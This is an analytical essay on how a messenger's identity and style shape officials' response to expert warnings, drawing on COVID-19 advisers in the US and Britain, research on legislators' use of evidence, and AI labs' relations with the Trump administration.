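Few experiments have varied who delivers a warning about AI, and none seems to have compared a lab's chief executive with other speakers. A 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans attributed good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. An experiment closer to a lab leader's position could attribute the same paragraph about a dangerous test result to a lab's chief executive, a university researcher or a government tester, and tell some readers that the speaker had donated to a political party. The nearest evidence on extinction risk measures the effect of a whole event.

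In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk, conversation and question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The survey had no comparison group and everyone heard the same speakers, so the results don't show whether the arguments or the people making them produced the change. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public or most experts.

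Of the attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. If officials respond the same way, a lab leader's warning would have the most effect on a minister who is new to AI and the least on her specialist advisers.

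## Anthony Fauci, Deborah Birx and Britain's pandemic advisers

Survey experiments can hold a message constant, but their participants don't make government decisions. The COVID-19 pandemic allows a rough comparison among people who did. In 2020 two doctors gave Donald Trump much the same advice in very different styles. Anthony Fauci, who had directed the US government's institute for infectious diseases since 1984, contradicted Trump in front of reporters. Deborah Birx, a former army doctor who had led America's HIV programme abroad, became the White House coronavirus coordinator in March 2020. She seldom contradicted Trump in public and learned to work around him. In Britain, the government's two most senior scientific advisers stood beside the prime minister at press conferences, while one of their predecessors set up a rival committee to criticize the government.

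### The same advice from two doctors

Fauci and Birx had their greatest success together. On 16 March 2020 Trump asked Americans to work from home and avoid groups of more than ten people for 15 days. At a briefing four days later, a reporter asked whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, could prevent COVID-19. Fauci said no, and Trump then said he felt good about the drug. On 29 March the two doctors took projections of deaths into the Oval Office. Trump was still willing to listen to Fauci after the public correction, and he gave up his hope of reopening the country by Easter and extended these guidelines by 30 days.

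Birx sounded different in public. In a television interview that month, she praised Trump's attention to the scientific literature and data. She later told congressional staff that she had been as direct inside the White House as she was with them, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Excerpts from Transcribed Interview with Dr. Deborah Birx*. That may well be true, but viewers saw only the praise.

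Birx gave her fullest public account under oath to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis in June 2022 (*A Hearing with Trump White House Coronavirus Response Coordinator Dr. Deborah Birx*, 2022). She thought the White House had broadly agreed to let data guide its response until 23 April 2020, when Trump wondered aloud at a briefing whether doctors could inject disinfectant, with Birx sitting a few feet away. She testified that a government scientist had encouraged him, and that when Trump finally turned to her, she said it was not a treatment. Many viewers thought she should have said much more.

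Birx also testified that her access to Trump was "quite limited" after mid-April. Fauci told the *Financial Times* in July that he had last seen Trump on 2 June. Birx was discreet and Fauci was outspoken, yet she lost access at least as early as he did, so manner does not explain either loss well. Policy explains the timing better, because Trump had stopped wanting the advice that both of them gave. On 16 April he published criteria for reopening that the doctors had helped to write, and the next day he called on Twitter for the "liberation" of three states whose governors were keeping restrictions in place.

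Fauci's popularity seems to have annoyed Trump as much as his corrections did. At a briefing on 28 July, Trump asked why Fauci had a high approval rating when he did not, and concluded that the reason could only be his own personality. Birx was more restrained, but when she said on television in August that the virus was "extraordinarily widespread", Trump called her response pathetic. That same weekend Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, said she had no confidence in Birx because she was Trump's appointee. Speaking softly about the president had made Birx look partisan to Democrats without winning her much favour with him.

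### Birx's reports to the governors

Unlike Fauci, Birx kept an office in the White House and regular dealings with the vice president's staff, and her team sent every governor a weekly report with data and recommendations for that state. After she lost Trump's support, the reports and her visits to governors became her main way of influencing policy. She testified that the White House communications team let her speak to local media.

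Officials asked Birx to change or delete parts of the guidance in the reports and held reports back from states during a winter outbreak, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In Axios' *Birx says Trump officials pushed to weaken COVID reports* (2022), Birx said that she made such changes about a quarter of the time and that the reports would not have gone out if she had refused. In her memoir, *Silent Invasion* (2022), she wrote that her team moved the passages officials had struck out to less conspicuous places in the same report and sent it back, a routine she summed up as "write, submit, revise, hide, resubmit".

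Birx thought the governors listened to her. She told the House that scientists at a Philadelphia children's hospital had modeled for her which restrictions would slow the virus while keeping most of society open, and that governors had studied the model and adopted the measures. New infections then fell, she said, though this might have been partly because people become more careful when hospitals fill up. Several of these governors were Republicans, who could take advice from Trump's own coordinator without appearing to side against him. By the summer, that would have been harder with advice from Fauci.

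Birx had kept her access to the governors by deceiving the people who approved the reports, and the damage appeared only when she described this in her memoir. An official who learns that an adviser has been hiding recommendations in a document has good reason to reread everything that adviser sends. The memoir also gave critics of public health officials an example they could quote.

### How Scott Atlas gained Trump's ear

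Scott Atlas was a radiologist at the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, and had no background in infectious disease. In the spring of 2020 he argued on Fox News and other conservative channels that lockdowns did more harm than good. He thought governments should protect the elderly and the sick and let life return to normal for everyone else. *The Atlas Dogma* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, is the fullest record of his time in government. The staff clearly opposed his policies, but they drew on interviews with Atlas and with Trump's own appointees.

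Atlas met Trump in the Oval Office in mid-July, and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, asked him that day to advise the president. Kushner hid the appointment at first, telling Atlas not to announce himself on conference calls and to keep his White House pass in his briefcase when he met Birx, who would be "sensitive and upset and threatened". Trump made the appointment public on 12 August.

Two days earlier Birx had warned Trump about the summer outbreak in the South in a rare meeting with him. Atlas replied that each surge would run the same course whatever anyone did. Afterwards she wrote to Fauci and two other doctors that the conclusion of the meeting was that Atlas was brilliant and Trump would now follow his guidance. On 21 August she wrote that she had no chance to counter the "Atlas dogma" because she no longer saw the president.

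Later that month Atlas invited four like-minded doctors to the White House, including Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford. Birx refused to attend and told the vice president's chief of staff that they were "a fringe group", but she offered to leave town if that would give the White House cover. Her quiet refusal nearly stopped the meeting, because Kushner suggested cancelling it. Atlas insisted on going ahead, and the doctors spent longer with Trump than scheduled. In 2025 Trump put Bhattacharya in charge of the National Institutes of Health, the agency that includes Fauci's old institute.

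Atlas was an issue advocate, and at least as combative as Fauci. Robert Redfield, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recalled that Atlas had argued with him loudly and aggressively. Trump's circle did not hold this against Atlas, because he recommended what many of them already wanted to do. Calvert's model predicts this selective exposure, although here the adviser's lean matched that of a president seeking re-election. One memo from Atlas's files contained the complaint that widespread testing set a goal that was "harming this president".

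Trump had stopped listening to both Fauci and Birx weeks or months before Atlas started work, so the word "displaced" slightly misdescribes what happened to them. Birx suspected that Atlas had been feeding data to senior officials since March. Even if she was right, Trump turned away from both doctors when only one of them was criticizing him.

Advisers who worked quietly had one clear success against Atlas. In August Atlas pushed to change the CDC's advice that all close contacts of an infected person should get tested. Redfield gave way but added that contacts should get a test if their doctor or local health officials recommended it. He thought he had "outmaneuvered" Atlas, because no doctor would advise against testing. Within two days of publication on 24 August, he realized that the public had read the new text as saying contacts need not get tested. State and local health officials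 protested, and Birx saw testing fall sharply. On 18 September Birx, Redfield and a CDC colleague restored the original advice, and it stayed in place despite Atlas's anger. Open protest from outside and determined officials inside had together succeeded where Redfield's clever drafting failed.

Atlas has always denied urging the government to let the virus spread, and said he advised targeted protection of vulnerable people. He left in November 2020 when his 130-day appointment ran out, according to a Politico report that the Worldwide Speakers Group reposted. Birx told the committee that fuller use of masks, testing and limits on indoor gatherings could have cut deaths after the first wave by 30% to 40%, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Opportunity lost to stop virus deaths, Birx asserts* reported. She had an interest in showing that her advice was right, and most of these measures relied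 on millions of people, who might not have followed them.

### Why Republicans stopped trusting Fauci

In April 2020, about eight in ten Americans trusted Fauci to give reliable information, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Within two years, only a quarter of Republicans did, according to polls by the health research organization KFF that Political Wire's *The Evolving Perceptions of Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026) summarizes. Medical Xpress (2022) reported a second series of polls, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about confidence in Fauci and counted people who leaned towards a party as members of it.

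| Date | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | KFF | about 80% | about 80% |
| September 2020 | KFF | 86% | 48% |
| April 2021 | Annenberg | 92% | 47% |
| January 2022 | Annenberg | 88% | 36% |
| By spring 2022 | KFF | a majority | about 25% |

The two pollsters asked different questions, so small gaps between their figures mean little. But the largest fall among Republicans clearly came between April and September 2020.

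That timing counts against the most popular explanation, Fauci's reversal on masks. On 8 March he said on television that people had no reason to walk around in masks. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, and Fauci later explained that officials had worried about shortages for hospital staff. In KFF's April poll, about two weeks after the change of advice, Republicans still trusted him as much as Democrats did. Democrats heard the same reversal and trusted him slightly more by September. The reversal may have hurt him later by giving his opponents something to quote. In July 2020 a White House official sent reporters a list of Fauci's early statements that had turned out wrong.

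Fauci's corrections of Trump are not a much better explanation on their own, since he had already contradicted the president on hydroxychloroquine before the April poll. Over the summer, however, Trump and his aides began to attack him, and restrictions he supported became a partisan issue. Republicans also had Trump as another source of medical advice. A 2020 YouGov poll found that 73% of Republicans trusted Trump's medical advice, compared with 33% of all Americans, while 51% of all Americans trusted Fauci's.

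*The COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kirzinger, Presiado and colleagues, 2023), KFF's review of three years of polling, found that Republicans also lost trust in the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, though neither agency had a leader as outspoken as Fauci. Annenberg's figure for Republican confidence in the CDC dropped from 62% to 50% in the two months to January 2022. Strong confidence in scientists in general fell by about the same amount in both parties between April 2020 and late 2022, from 27% to 15% among Republicans and from 52% to 41% among Democrats, according to The Independent. General disillusionment with science therefore can't explain why Fauci lost Republicans' trust but kept Democrats'.

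The best evidence that party affects trust came after Fauci retired. In April 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office, KFF found that 51% of Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines, up from 40% in 2023, while Democrats' trust had fallen from 88% to 70%. Trust in the FDA moved the same way. Some of this shift reflects changes in what the agencies were telling people about vaccines, but both parties clearly pay attention to who is in charge.

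Fauci's conduct may have mattered more in the second decline, from April 2021. He was by then chief medical adviser to Joe Biden, and in November 2021 he told CBS that his critics were really criticizing science, "because I represent science". That remark was likely to persuade sceptics that he confused his opinions with the evidence. But the CDC's drop that winter suggests that there was also a broader cause. Birx blamed some of it on the agencies, saying in her written testimony that from 2021 they gave out "muddled and contradicting" information that they later had to correct.

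An experiment could settle how much Fauci's name mattered by putting it on a message for some readers and removing it for others. The nearest large test compared him with other spokespeople. In a 2021 study, Ahmad Abu-Akel, Andreas Spitz and Robert West asked 12,194 people in six countries how willing they were to share a call for social distancing. People were most willing when it came from Fauci, followed by a government spokesperson and then a celebrity. Those who felt positively towards the spokesperson were also more willing to share it. The messenger effect favoured a scientist, but most respondents lived outside the United States, in countries where Fauci was not a party symbol.

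In another experiment, conducted in 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse COVID-19 vaccines reported intentions to get vaccinated 7.0% higher than those who saw Democratic politicians endorse them, and 5.7% higher than a comparison group. Fauci was not a Republican politician, so he could not have provided the same cue by speaking more carefully.

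### The dispute over Fauci in 2026

The quarrel continued after Fauci's career ended. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has long accused him of lying to Congress about the origins of the virus, which Fauci denies. In July 2026 Paul released more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diary (CBS News, *Fauci diaries, released by Sen. Rand Paul, touch on COVID origins*, 2026). According to The Washington Post's *Fauci's diary reveals his thoughts on a 'rambling' Trump* (2026), Fauci had complained privately about Trump's "rambling" and enjoyed the coverage of his own role. Crozier's *Fauci's diary details outrage toward 'far right,' coziness with Biden* (2026) reported that he also railed against "far right" critics and described strong support from Biden.

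Republicans could take the diary as proof that they had been right about him. But it cannot have caused the earlier fall in trust, because nobody outside his circle had read it. It also shows that advisers can write warmly about one president and scornfully about another without their public advice being wrong, so perceived partisanship is an unreliable guide to the quality of advice.

On 29 July Fauci appeared before Paul's committee and refused more than 100 times to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Neergaard and Swenson (2026) explained in *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* that Biden had pardoned him in early 2025, but that some Republicans suggested prosecutors could still charge him with any new perjury. Greene (2026) reported in *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*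 that on 6 August the committee voted 8 to 7, along party lines, to hold him in contempt of Congress.

Later that month David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to one charge of conspiring to defraud the government (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). House investigators had earlier published emails in which Morens discussed ways to keep correspondence from public records requests. The plea gave Fauci's critics evidence of misconduct close to him that was unrelated to style or party. Even so, the contempt case slowed. Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that doubts among Trump's own officials were holding it up. On 21 September, Brandenburg's *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* (2026) still urged the department not to prosecute.

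### How SAGE advised British ministers

The British government convenes its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for particular crises. SAGE first met about the new virus in January 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it. Officials sent it questions, and specialist groups on subjects such as modelling and behaviour wrote papers in reply. SAGE discussed the papers, and its minutes recorded an agreed view and how confident members were in it. Vallance and Whitty then took that view to ministers, who weighed it against economic and political advice from elsewhere.

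In Pielke's terms, SAGE was a science arbiter, which answered ministers' questions and left the decision to them. Critics have long complained that such a committee depends on the quality of the questions, and that an agreed view hides disagreement among its members. Vallance and Whitty also had a job that fitted the arbiter's role less well. From March 2020 they regularly stood on either side of Boris Johnson, the prime minister, at televised press conferences, where they explained the data and he announced the policy.

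Ministers repeated that they were "following the science". The phrase suggested that the evidence led to one policy and that scientists had chosen it. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had first welcomed the phrase but soon found it "a millstone round our necks". The BBC also faulted the slogan because the scientists were sometimes wrong. Key advisers admitted to the Inquiry that they had underestimated how quickly the virus was spreading and overestimated their ability to control it.

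David King, chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, thought this arrangement too secretive. The government had not published SAGE's membership or minutes. In April 2020 *The Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief political adviser, had been attending its meetings. King recruited a group of scientists, called it Independent SAGE, and held its first meeting on YouTube on 4 May. The government published a list of SAGE's participants the same day and began to publish its minutes at the end of the month. Journalists and members of Parliament had also been demanding this information, so King deserves only part of the credit.

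Independent SAGE told the public what it thought the government should do. Later in May it said 1 June was too soon to reopen English schools, and in July it called for a strategy to eliminate the virus from the country. Ministers began reopening schools on 1 June anyway and never adopted elimination. The group's admirers thought the public deserved to hear scientists argue in the open. Others complained that people could confuse the group with the official committee because of its name, and so mistake an advocacy group for a science arbiter.

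### Whether louder advice would have brought an earlier lockdown

Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025) examines how the governments of the United Kingdom made such decisions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett found that they often did "too little, too late". She also found that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of the governments' actions and failures to act. Modelling suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a figure that Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) also reports.

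The Inquiry blamed the scientific advisers as well as the politicians. It found that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but that SAGE's experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The BBC reported that it also found Whitty had wanted to wait for the World Health Organization rather than have Britain be the first country to abandon containment. Until the middle of March, the plan had been to adjust restrictions to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer. Vallance told the Inquiry that the scientists had been wrong to think they could do this precisely enough.

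More forceful advice before about 13 March would therefore have pressed ministers to carry out a mistaken plan. On that day SAGE recorded that Britain probably had more cases than it had thought and was further along the epidemic curve. Louder advice could have helped only in the next ten days, and Vallance did press ministers then. He later wrote that he had argued for a lockdown more strongly than anyone and that senior officials had told him off for it. Infections were doubling every few days, so a public warning from Vallance and Whitty might have brought the lockdown forward by several days and saved thousands of lives. But Whitty had reasons for caution, since he feared that a long lockdown would harm people who were poor or isolated.

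The autumn is a better test, because by then the advice was timely and firm. On 21 September 2020 Vallance and Whitty appeared on television without a minister and warned that Britain could have 50,000 new cases a day by mid-October if infections kept doubling every week. The same day, SAGE put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown at the top of a list of measures to consider immediately. Johnson chose milder measures, including a 10 p.m. closing time for pubs. On 12 October he announced tiered regional restrictions at a press conference where Whitty said he was not confident that even the basic version of the strictest tier would be enough. SAGE's September minutes came out that night, and the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit-breaker the next day. Johnson resisted until 31 October, when he announced a second national lockdown.

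Two advisers had warned the public and disagreed with the prime minister to his face, and a published document showed that he had rejected their committee's leading option. This pressure brought forward a few restrictions and perhaps made the eventual lockdown harder to avoid, but the lockdown still came too late. A government that resisted such forceful advice in October would probably not have acted very differently in March if its advisers had been slightly more forceful then.

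### The case for restraint and the case against it

Defenders of Vallance and Whitty's restraint can point out that both kept their posts throughout the pandemic, while Johnson imposed three national lockdowns that many in his own party hated. The two advisers could disagree with him in October partly because they had not spent the summer campaigning against him. Vallance, who had served Conservative prime ministers, became science minister in a Labour government in 2024, which suggests that Labour did not see him as a Conservative partisan.

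The American experience suggests that restraint alone did not keep the British advisers at Johnson's side. Birx was restrained too, but Trump stopped seeing her within weeks. Johnson mostly accepted that the virus was dangerous and that he needed scientists beside him, and Labour usually wanted stricter rules than he did, so neither party leader had much to gain from attacking the advisers. Their access did not guarantee them a say in policy. Vallance told the Inquiry that the Treasury had not consulted the scientists about Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidized restaurant meals in August 2020.

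Critics of Whitty and Vallance's restraint think it let ministers hide behind them. When the two stood next to Johnson in March, viewers couldn't tell which parts of the policy came from the scientists and which from the politicians, and SAGE's minutes were secret. An adviser who stands there silently appears to endorse whatever the minister announces. The same thing had happened in Washington in 1970, when Nixon's administration kept asking Congress for an airliner that its own secret panel had advised against.

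The events of October 2020 suggest that publishing scientific advice is a remedy that does not require advisers to become campaigners. Once SAGE's minutes were public, Johnson could no longer claim that he was simply following its advice, and Whitty and Vallance had not needed to denounce him. But committees may word their minutes more cautiously when they know that reporters will read them. Publication also depends on ministers allowing it, and the virus spread during the three weeks between SAGE's September meeting and the release of its minutes.

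The Inquiry recommended broader participation in SAGE, including open recruitment of its experts, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). This would address part of King's complaint, but it would not free the committee to campaign. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported that a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the Inquiry's report "sobering reading" and promised a detailed response in due course.

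## How legislators and officials use expert advice

Few researchers have experimented on officials, who are harder to recruit than students or survey panels. Existing studies mostly count what officials cite or test whether research findings change their minds. They suggest that officials usually respond to evidence they are shown, but that Democrats and Republicans in the US choose different evidence on their own.

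### What each party cites

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined 49,345 reports and hearings from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological lean. They matched the references in these documents to a database of scientific papers. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year term.

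The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared on both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% the researchers would expect if party made no difference. Papers cited only once could not appear on both sides, but the gap remained without them. Among papers cited at least twice in congressional documents, both parties had cited 31.1%, compared with an expected 58.7%. For example, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each wrote about the minimum wage. The Urban Institute cited several papers on its effect on income distribution, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but research on jobs. They cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

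These figures don't show a messenger effect. A committee may cite a paper because it supports a decision its members have already made, and the two parties often asked different questions. Scientists are also mostly Democrats and may study subjects that interest Democrats more. Furnas and his co-authors checked whether Republicans used hearings more for political display, or relied more on witnesses who didn't work in universities or research, and found no sign of either.

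*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that government bodies at every level relied most heavily on think tanks for science-based policy information. An AI lab's test results may therefore reach a committee through a think tank that only one party trusts.

### Whom officials trust

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. Among the Democrats, 96.0% trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of the Republicans. Scientists had the complete trust of 44.1% of the Democrats and 9.9% of the Republicans. On matters of public policy, 61.2% of Democrats and 22.8% of Republicans rated the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, as very trustworthy.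 For the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, the figures were 40.7% and 8.2%.

In both parties, these insiders trusted scientists more than ordinary voters of the same party did, so experiments on the public may exaggerate how sceptical officials are. The gap between Republican and Democratic insiders was about the same size on the question about advising government as on whether scientists produce useful knowledge. This suggests that Republican insiders' distrust isn't only about scientists giving policy advice. Avoiding policy recommendations would therefore probably solve only part of an adviser's problem with Republicans who distrust scientists.

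The survey is a limited guide to AI labs because it asked about scientists and scientific bodies, not companies. Its published figures also combine congressional staff with all the other groups, so they can't show which sources staff trust or why.

### What officials do with evidence they are given

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. He chose the debates so that some findings would be more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. The policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran his analysis and got almost exactly the same results.

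Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied how officials in Brazil respond to evidence and act on it. In their first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in order to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They were willing to give up more tickets for larger studies, which also changed their beliefs more. Whether the study came from a rich or a poor country made no difference. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs.

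The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a convention. The researchers invited a random group to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a town sent them by 10 percentage points.

The messengers in Brazil were highly acceptable to the mayors. A nonpartisan association of municipalities that the mayors trusted hosted the session, and researchers from well-known universities helped organize it. Hjort's team noted that a bare recommendation from the same people might have worked as well as the evidence did. They left open how mayors would have received the findings from a think tank or a journalist. The letters were also cheap and easy to send, unlike most rules for AI developers.

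Officials can accept evidence and still misjudge its strength. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested 400 people recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. The policymakers expected development programmes to do more good than the researchers did, and were more confident in their estimates, despite knowing less about the programmes.

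Vivalt and Coville compared participants with an ideal reasoner who closes a fraction *k* of the gap between an old estimate and a new result. This fraction is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate divided by the sum of the variances of the old estimate and the new result. Suppose an official expects free school meals to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points, and a study finds 5. If the study's result is as uncertain as her estimate, *k* is one half and she should move to 4. If its variance is three times as large, *k* is one quarter and she should move to 3.5.

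Participants saw made-up results, including one study whose result was 2 points above or below their own estimate, with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the margins of error. In this setting, the two biases could lead someone to expect almost 10% more from a programme than an ideal reasoner would. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers. Participants noticed differences in precision better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of its margin of error.

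A lab could use that last finding by telling officials how many times it ran a test. If the preference for good news extends to AI, officials will change their views less after a warning than after a reassurance, however the speaker sounds. That is only a guess, since the participants were judging aid programmes they hoped would work.

The officials Lee surveyed accepted unwelcome findings, while the committees Furnas studied rarely cited the same papers as their opponents. These results are compatible because Lee gave officials the evidence and asked for their views, whereas committees choose their own sources, in public, with a case to make. Their choices resemble the selective exposure that Calvert's model predicts. Partisanship may therefore harm a lab most when a committee decides whom to invite, before anybody hears the lab's warning.

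### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An official can believe an adviser and still not use the advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that information must have three qualities in the eyes of its intended users. It must be credible, meaning scientifically sound; salient, meaning relevant to a decision they face and available in time; and legitimate, meaning produced by a fair process that took account of their own side's interests and concerns. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by the same group, concluded that attempts to bring science into policy are more likely to work when they strengthen all three together.

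Advice can fail because its audience finds it irrelevant, illegitimate or not credible. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was written for the governments in the UN biodiversity treaty, but they had little interest in the questions its scientists chose and largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved, which was a complaint about legitimacy. Credibility also depends on the audience. Cash's team described how a state's officials might trust a peer-reviewed groundwater survey because the state's best geologists had done it, while local landowners dismissed it because the geologists didn't know local conditions.

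When officials help choose the research questions, they get more relevant answers, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Scientists who keep officials away protect their credibility but may study questions that don't matter to officials.

Some institutions have managed the balance. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers decided what a computer model of the region's groundwater should test, such as a limit on pumping. Federal scientists did the modelling and had it peer reviewed. The local water district's manager and a county agricultural adviser went between the groups, and both answered to more than one of them. Several districts in Texas had no such links in the late 1990s. Their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to convince their constituents.

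This evidence is weaker than an experiment. Cash and his co-authors drew on case studies, workshops and earlier research. They did not measure the three qualities before knowing how each case turned out, and after a failure it is easy to decide which one was missing. They acknowledged that they had no formula for balancing the qualities. The distinction is still useful because it separates complaints that officials often treat as one.

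For example, a lab might warn a committee that its new model can find flaws in hospital software. Even if the committee's staff accept the test results and a bill on hospital security is coming up for a vote, members could reject the warning if they think the lab worked out its proposed law with the other party. A calmer chief executive would do little to answer that objection, but letting experts those members trust design the next test would do more.

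### Advisers inside government

Officials also have their own experts. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff, 2026). The position came through a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which so few Republican insiders rated as very trustworthy. An adviser with this background can tell a senator whether a lab has interpreted its test correctly.

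Expert advice also reaches legislators through their colleagues. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) reports that when the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills, they became more likely to co-sponsor those bills, as did the legislators' officemates. Christian Fong found that when a legislator joined a new committee mid-term, the colleagues who usually worked with that legislator began voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) suggested that the most influential go-betweens may be people already inside government. A well-informed member who vouches for a lab's warning could influence colleagues more than the chief executive's tone on television does.

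Dealing with the same officials repeatedly should help a lab whose claims turn out to be right. Cash's team noted that credibility changes as users find out whether earlier predictions came true. An agency can check a claim that a model finds software flaws by running the model, but it can't check a claim that later models might escape human control in time for the answer to be useful. Most of the experiments on officials measured their response to a single message, and none used a messenger who was selling the product under discussion.

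Officials also answer to a party. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how AI policymaking in American states looked bipartisan at first and then became more partisan. An official who privately accepts a lab's evidence, as Lee's policymakers accepted theirs, may still have to vote against the lab's proposal if the party opposes it.

### The missing experiment

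An experiment about AI seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing messengers on officials. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organization. The researchers measured engagement by whether offices clicked on links and signed up for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the plain description and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Emphasizing ethics worked as well as emphasizing economic competition, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reported that ethical arguments engaged both parties equally. Offices in states with less experience of AI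 responded more.

However, every email came from the same sender, and clicking on a link doesn't show that the reader believed the message. An experiment on the messenger's effect would give officials the same safety claim, vary only the speaker's job, tone or party ties, and ask how likely they thought the danger was and whether they wanted a briefing. No published experiment of this kind has turned up.

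Testing how a messenger's style affects officials looks feasible. *What policymakers want* (2026) describes a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 local American policymakers weighed different kinds of evidence about a policy. To have a good chance of detecting a penalty as large as the one Dr Wilson incurred for proposing compulsory flu shots, researchers would need roughly 250 officials for each version of the message, so a sample of 1,713 could cover six versions. To detect a difference of that size between the two parties' penalties, they would need about 1,000 officials per version, and the same sample could not cover even two.

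Local officials are easier to recruit than senators or ministers, who are too few for a large experiment. An invented chief executive would lack the history that officials associate with a real one. To use a real chief executive's name, researchers would need that person's permission to put it on messages in different styles, and some officials would already have met the executive.

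## Anthropic, the White House and the Pentagon, October 2025 to March 2026

Some of Donald Trump's officials had reasons to dislike Anthropic long before they quarrelled with it over a contract. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post urging his friends to vote for Kamala Harris. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) lists other possible grievances. Amodei's sister Daniela, another co-founder, donated to Harris's campaign. Anthropic hired three people who had worked on AI policy under Joe Biden: Ben Buchanan, who had helped design export controls that Trump later dismantled; Elizabeth Kelly, who had headed the government's AI Safety Institute; and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the National Security Council. In March 2025 Anthropic took its legal work away from two law firms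 that had reached settlements with Trump.

Anthropic and the White House also disagreed about policy. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, favored. Amodei criticized the proposal, which failed. Anthropic said it preferred a single federal standard but would support California's efforts to regulate AI until Congress passed one.

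Several of Trump's advisers distrusted AI labs' warnings before taking office. On his podcast in 2023, Sacks warned that leading labs would push for rules that only they could follow. In July 2024 JD Vance, then a senator, told a hearing he worried about "preemptive overregulation" that would entrench the biggest technology companies. Both meant the industry's leaders in general, including OpenAI, so their argument can't have come from Anthropic's ties to Democrats.

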